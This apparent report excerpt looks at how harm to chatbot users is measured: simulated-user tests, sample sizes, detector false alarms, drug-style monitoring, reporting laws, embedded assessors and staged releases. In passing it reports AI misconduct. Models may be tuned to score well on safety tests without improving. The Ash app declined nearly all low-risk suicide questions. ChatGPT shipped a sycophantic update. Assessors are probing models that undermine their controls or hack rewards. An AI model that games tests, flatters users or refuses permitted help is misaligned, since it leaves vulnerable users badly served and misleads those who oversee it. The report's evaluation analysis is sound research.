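| Simulated users | No person takes part, and the user's behaviour may be stereotyped | Cheap, and fast enough for every update | Exposes no users to harm | Which features of a user or an instruction change the chatbot's replies |
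| Replayed transcripts | Real messages, but the user can't react | Cheap to run, but transcripts are hard to obtain | Needs consent and careful removal of personal details | How different models reply at the same point |
| Live experiment | Real users with their own purposes | Fast for a company with many users | May expose people to a worse model without their knowledge | How a new version affects whatever the company measures |
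| Trial with volunteers | Real people, often with set tasks | Expensive, and takes weeks or months | Participants consent, but researchers can't knowingly endanger them | How a feature of the chatbot affects people's feelings and intentions |

Simulation is the only one of these methods that lets a developer test dangerous situations at little cost before every release. SIM-VAIL paid its doctors $65 a session for 31 sessions, about $2,000 in total, and automated the rest of the work. But a good result shows only that the chatbot gives acceptable replies to another language model. In the medical-advice study, people using chatbots did far worse than the models' own answers suggested, and tests with simulated users could miss a similar gap in mental health.

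A sensible plan is to screen each update with simulations and save trials with real users for features that last through many updates, such as memory or a warm personality. If a simulation shows a decline, the company could decide how many sensitive conversations it needs to observe before going further, then release the model to a small share of users first. It could also check whether models with worse simulated scores produce more bad replies in live use. The simulation needs fixing if they never do, but if they usually do, the company should be much more reluctant to disregard its results.

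### When the score becomes the target

A test can lose its value once companies start trying to do well on it. On OpenAI's first test for delusions and mania, ChatGPT's default model scored 0.273 in August 2025, and an updated version scored 0.926 by October. Failures on the test fell by 90%, while OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its standards in such conversations fell by 65–80%. The larger drop on the test isn't surprising, since OpenAI had built the test from cases that its existing models handled badly.

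The same thing could happen with simulated users. OpenAI says its dynamic tests have helped make its models safer, which is a good reason to have them. But if a company trains a model on conversations with one simulated user, the model may learn to handle that user's way of talking and do no better with a frightened teenager who writes in fragments. The previous model's score on simulated self-harm conversations had risen from 0.852 to 0.967 in a single update. If some of that gain came from learning the test, the later fall to 0.901 would partly be a return to the model's real level. OpenAI's published results don't show whether this happened.

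Companies also have a commercial reason to want high scores. epachesky's newsletter post *How do we understand when AI chatbots fail* mentions that a wellness app called Flourish advertised having the highest score on VERA-MH, a mental health test that uses simulated users, as a sign of its safety. Customers can't easily tell whether such a score reflects a safer product or one tuned to the test. Weilnhammer and colleagues have published SIM-VAIL's profiles and conversations, so other researchers can check the work, but developers can also train their models on the published material.

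One defence is to keep part of the test away from the people who train the model. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against deliberate attacks, it took half the prompts from an attacking program that it had not used in training. A company could do the same with simulated users by having several models play them and reserving some of those models for the final test. An independent evaluator could keep its own profiles secret and change them regularly.

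A chatbot can also score well while serving users badly. It could pass many of these tests by giving a helpline number to anyone who mentions sadness. Ash directly answered only about 5% of the questions on suicide that clinicians had rated very low risk, whereas the GPT-5 models answered all of them. In *Lost in Delusion*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as safe as GPT-5.5 but more dismissive of people's feelings. Someone who gets a cold or evasive reply may stop asking for help, but a test that counts only forbidden replies would still record the conversation as a success.

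## Finding harm after launch

Some harms are too rare for any test before launch to detect reliably, however realistic its conversations are. For example, OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A developer would want to know if an update made these signs more common, but a change in something this rare would be hard to detect before launch.

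### How large a test would have to be

If each participant has the same chance p of showing a sign of crisis in a given week, the chance that a trial of n people includes nobody who does is:

P(none) = (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.0007 and 1,000 participants, this is about 0.50, so the trial has an even chance of containing no cases at all. For a 95% chance of at least one, it would need about 4,300 people:

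n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0007) ≈ 4,300

One case would prove little, since the chatbot may not have caused it. To find out whether an update makes matters worse, researchers have to compare people who use it with people who don't. Suppose it raises the weekly share from 0.07% to 0.08%. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

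The 1.96 sets the significance level, the chance of a false alarm if the two versions are equally safe, at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the rise if it is real, at 80%. With p₁ at 0.0007 and p₂ at 0.0008, each group needs about 1.2 million people. The trials OpenAI and academic researchers have run with volunteers had about 1,000 to 3,500 participants. Yet among 800 million weekly users, the same rise would mean 80,000 more people showing signs of crisis each week.

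Larger effects are easier to find. Detecting a doubling from 0.07% to 0.14% would take about 34,000 people in each group, which is expensive but possible. Researchers could also recruit people at high risk, though this would be hard to justify ethically. If 5% of the participants would show signs anyway, detecting the same one-seventh rise would take about 16,000 people in each group.

### Why complete records are not enough

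After launch, the developer has millions of users and a record of what the chatbot told them. It still has to find the few conversations that matter. Suppose a condition affects one person in 10,000, and a detector has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. That means it flags 99% of the people who have the condition and correctly ignores 99% of those who don't. Among a million people:

- 100 have the condition, and the detector flags 99 of them.
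- 999,900 don't have it, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are correct. OpenAI makes the same comparison with rare diseases to explain why its system flags some conversations by mistake. The example is close to OpenAI's real task, since OpenAI estimates that one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania.

A second check on the flagged cases helps. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, about half of the remaining alarms would be correct. In practice, both programs may well wrongly flag the same horror story or joke.

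False alarms also make it harder to compare versions of a model. With this detector, a rise in the true rate from 0.07% to 0.08% would raise the share of users flagged from 1.069% to 1.078%. Detecting this difference would require about 17 million people in each group, compared with 1.2 million if there were no false alarms.

A company can correct its estimate for false alarms if it knows how often they occur:

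true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

With 1.069% flagged and a false-alarm rate of 1%, this gives the right answer, 0.07%. But if the company wrongly believed the false-alarm rate was 0.95%, it would calculate a true rate of 0.12%. That error of 0.05 percentage points would make the problem look 70% more common than it is.

### How monitoring works for medicines

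Drug regulators have long accepted that trials miss rare harms. They rely on post-market monitoring, the systematic collection of evidence about harm after a product is released. It begins with reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers. Analysts then look for signals, meaning side effects that appear unusually often in the reports about one drug. A simple measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

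PRR = share of this drug's reports that mention the side effect ÷ share of all other drugs' reports that mention it

If 5% of the reports about a new drug mention fainting, compared with 1% for other drugs, the ratio is 5. That is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the drug causes fainting, since a news story about fainting could have prompted the reports. Researchers follow up by comparing people who took the drug with similar people who didn't, often using hospital or insurance records. The regulator can then require a warning, restrict the drug or have it withdrawn.

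Reports collected after launch quickly revealed a harm from RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus that the United States approved in August 1998. In trials before approval, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed a dangerous bowel blockage, compared with 1 of about 4,600 in the comparison group. The difference could easily have been due to chance. By July 1999 the national reporting system had received 15 reports of the blockage, and health officials recommended suspending use of the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew it that October. A study comparing affected infants with healthy ones confirmed the link, and the usual estimate is about one extra case per 10,000 infants vaccinated.

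Good monitoring doesn't guarantee a quick response, as Merck's delay in withdrawing Vioxx showed. Monitoring would also be harder for chatbots than for vaccines. A child's medical record shows which vaccine the child received and when, but few doctors ask about chatbots, and users seldom know which version of a model they were talking to. A vaccine side effect such as a bowel blockage is easier to identify than a gradual withdrawal from friends.

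Psychiatric hospitals could still use the method that confirmed the RotaShield link. They could ask patients admitted with a first episode of psychosis about their chatbot use, and ask similar people without psychosis the same questions. Starting with people who are already ill avoids the need for millions of participants. It would be hard to tell which came first, because early psychosis may itself lead someone to talk to a chatbot more.

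### What exists for AI

The AI Incident Database is a public collection run by a non-profit, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a similar monitor. Both draw heavily on news reports. They can show that a type of harm exists and let one developer learn from another's failure. But journalists are much more likely to cover a death that leads to a lawsuit than a teenager who stops seeing friends. The number of entries also depends on journalists' interest, so it can't show whether harm is becoming more common.

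As of late 2026, legal reporting duties cover only part of the harm to chatbot users. The broadest duty is in the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Under the code of practice, a developer should make its first report within 10 days of learning that its model was involved in a death, or within 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health. This could cover a suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT, but only if the company learns of the death and sees a likely connection. The authorities don't have to publish what the company tells them. The Act's separate reporting duty for high-risk systems will have little effect before December 2027.

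Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law has required large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. These include injuries or deaths that result from the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, and harm from a catastrophic risk. One user's suicide would not normally qualify. The state's companion-chatbot law requires yearly counts of crisis referrals, but these won't show what happened to the people referred.

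Makers of medical devices have much wider duties. In the United States, they must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have contributed to, usually within 30 days. Regulators do not normally treat general-purpose chatbots as medical devices, even though people ask them about symptoms.

Companies' own monitoring covers far more conversations than any public system, but it checks only for the harms they have thought of. It also can't cover models that people download and run on their own computers.

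User-support groups learn about consequences that logs don't record. The form behind the Human Line Project's 185 reports has questions for relatives about arrests, lost homes, lost custody of children and hospital admissions. But it records only which product the person used, not which version, and only 86 of the reports gave a date for the start of the harm. More than two thirds of the reports came from North America. Morrin and colleagues call for studies that follow people over time and relate any harm to particular model updates, which would require information from both users and developers.

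### Who can see the evidence and who can act

| Evidence | Who can see it | What they can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | The developer, and users for their own conversations | The developer can change or withdraw the model |
| What happens in the user's life | Users, relatives, doctors and teachers | Help the user, complain, report the harm or sue |
| Serious-incident reports | The authority that receives them | Ask for more information and, in some cases, impose fines |
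| Press reports and incident databases | Everyone | Study the problem and press for changes |

Of the parties in the table, only the user normally sees both a conversation and its consequences. Regulators can demand records, as the US Federal Trade Commission has done, but they generally need to suspect a problem before they know what to ask for.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside assessors more access to this kind of internal information. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions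 in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

The terms for outside reviewers have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked its publication, though it made no redactions. Greater access has not led to greater openness about the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

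That assessment covered how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which has little to do with harm to users. None of the titles in METR's list of publications up to 5 November 2026 concerns harm to chatbot users either. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a wider role for Accenture, a consulting firm that will red-team models and test safeguards. Accenture will draw on its knowledge of how businesses use AI, which might lead it to consider ordinary users, but the announcement doesn't mention them.

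On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, which it said will initially focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month investigation by six people into whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

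The fourth agreement comes closest to addressing harm to users. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the developers intended). A good test for manipulation could help protect users, but the review won't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

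The published scopes mostly concern severe risks and the behaviour of models inside the companies. There is a reasonable case for starting there, because few people are qualified to do this work and outsiders can't examine an unreleased model without a company's help, whereas anyone can test a released chatbot. But outsiders need that help just as much to see how a released chatbot behaves across millions of conversations.

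To assess harm to users, an assessor would need the rate of flagged conversations for each version, the results of live experiments and any warnings that staff gave before a launch. These warnings might be hard to find under OpenAI's current rules. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can see the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI staff reportedly discussed the sycophancy of the April 2025 update in a Slack channel before its release, so an assessor under these rules could have missed the clearest warning.

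Publication rules also suit some risks better than others. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But if a chatbot is encouraging delusions, users and their families could protect themselves better if they knew at once.

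OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of assessment, and said it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded assessors, including how to fund them and keep them independent. Governments could require some of the assessors to study harm to users as a condition of that support. Those assessors would need different skills, such as clinical experience and knowledge of how to study populations.

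### The privacy objection

Monitoring for harm means examining conversations in which people may have revealed things they have told nobody else. Some people may stop confiding in a chatbot if they think the company is watching, including those who have nobody else to talk to. False alarms strengthen this objection to monitoring. If staff read every conversation flagged by the detector in the earlier example, about 99 out of 100 would be from people without the condition.

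The risk to privacy depends on what the company does with an alarm. If the company only wants to know whether a problem is becoming more common, software can label the conversations and report the totals without anyone reading them. Alerting a parent or the police is far more intrusive, so it should require much stronger evidence.

Several safeguards can reduce the risk further:

- Reviewers check the software on a small sample of conversations from people who have agreed to this, with names removed.
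- The company keeps the labels for a limited time and never uses them for advertising.
- Outside researchers send their analysis to a secure system and receive only totals.
- An independent auditor checks who has looked at the data.

Each privacy safeguard has a drawback. Anthropic's Clio tool groups conversations by topic and shows staff summaries only of groups above a minimum size, which protects individuals but can hide a rare harm. If the company cuts the link between conversations and accounts, it can't see that the same person has stayed up talking to the chatbot every night for a month. Replacing the account name with a code would preserve that pattern, but a long enough history can identify someone without a name. If reviewers read conversations only with permission, their sample may be unrepresentative, because people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

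Using software to count serious harms seems justified for a product with hundreds of millions of users, provided the company tells them about it. Having staff routinely read what the software flags is much harder to defend when nearly all the flags are false alarms.

### Are users the test subjects?

Relying on evidence from after launch also means experimenting on the public. Unlike people in a drug trial, who learn the known risks and agree to take part, someone who opens ChatGPT to ask about a rash has not agreed to help find out whether a new version encourages delusions. Companies could also use monitoring as an excuse to skip tests that would find faults sooner, as a simple test for sycophancy might have done in April 2025.

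Better testing before launch only partly addresses this objection, because it can't rule out rare harms. But a company can limit how many people are exposed while it learns more. A staged release begins as an A/B test on a small, randomly chosen group of users, and the company extends it only if the results are acceptable. The company also sets a stopping rule in advance, which specifies the results that would halt the release.

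The table shows how this could work if 0.07% of users of the old version show signs of crisis each week. It assumes a one-week test, perfect detection and 800 million users after full release.

| Users in each group | Rise the test has an 80% chance of detecting | Extra people showing signs during the test | Extra people each week after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34,000 | 0.07% to 0.14% | 24 | 560,000 |
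| 150,000 | 0.07% to 0.10% | 45 | 240,000 |
| 1.2 million | 0.07% to 0.08% | 120 | 80,000 |

If an update doubled the rate at which people show signs of crisis, a test on 34,000 people would probably reveal it after about 24 extra cases, compared with more than half a million after an immediate full release. The test would still expose some people to a worse product. Detectors make mistakes, so in practice the groups would have to be much larger. ChatGPT has enough users even for groups of 17 million, but a test on a companion app with 100,000 users could detect only large effects.

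The company has to set the rule in advance because it will want to look at the results more than once. If it checks five times as the data accumulate, using a 5% significance level each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% even when both versions are equally safe. Using a level of about 1.6% at each check brings that chance back to 5%. Without a fixed rule, a company that wants to launch could also dismiss a bad result as a false alarm, or keep collecting data until the difference looks smaller. The rule should also specify a minimum number of users.

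In many drug trials, an independent committee sees the results as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial. Outside assessors could do the same for a chatbot if the developer published the stopping rule before release and agreed to follow their decision. This would give the assessors some influence over what happens to users, which none of the arrangements announced in October and November does.

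Staged release works poorly for finding harm that takes months to appear. Developers could instead withhold a lasting feature, such as memory, from a random group of users for six months and compare them with everyone else. Leaving teenagers out of the early stages of a release protects them from the least-tested version, but those stages then provide little evidence of how the product will affect them. Developers should therefore give teenagers access in stages too.
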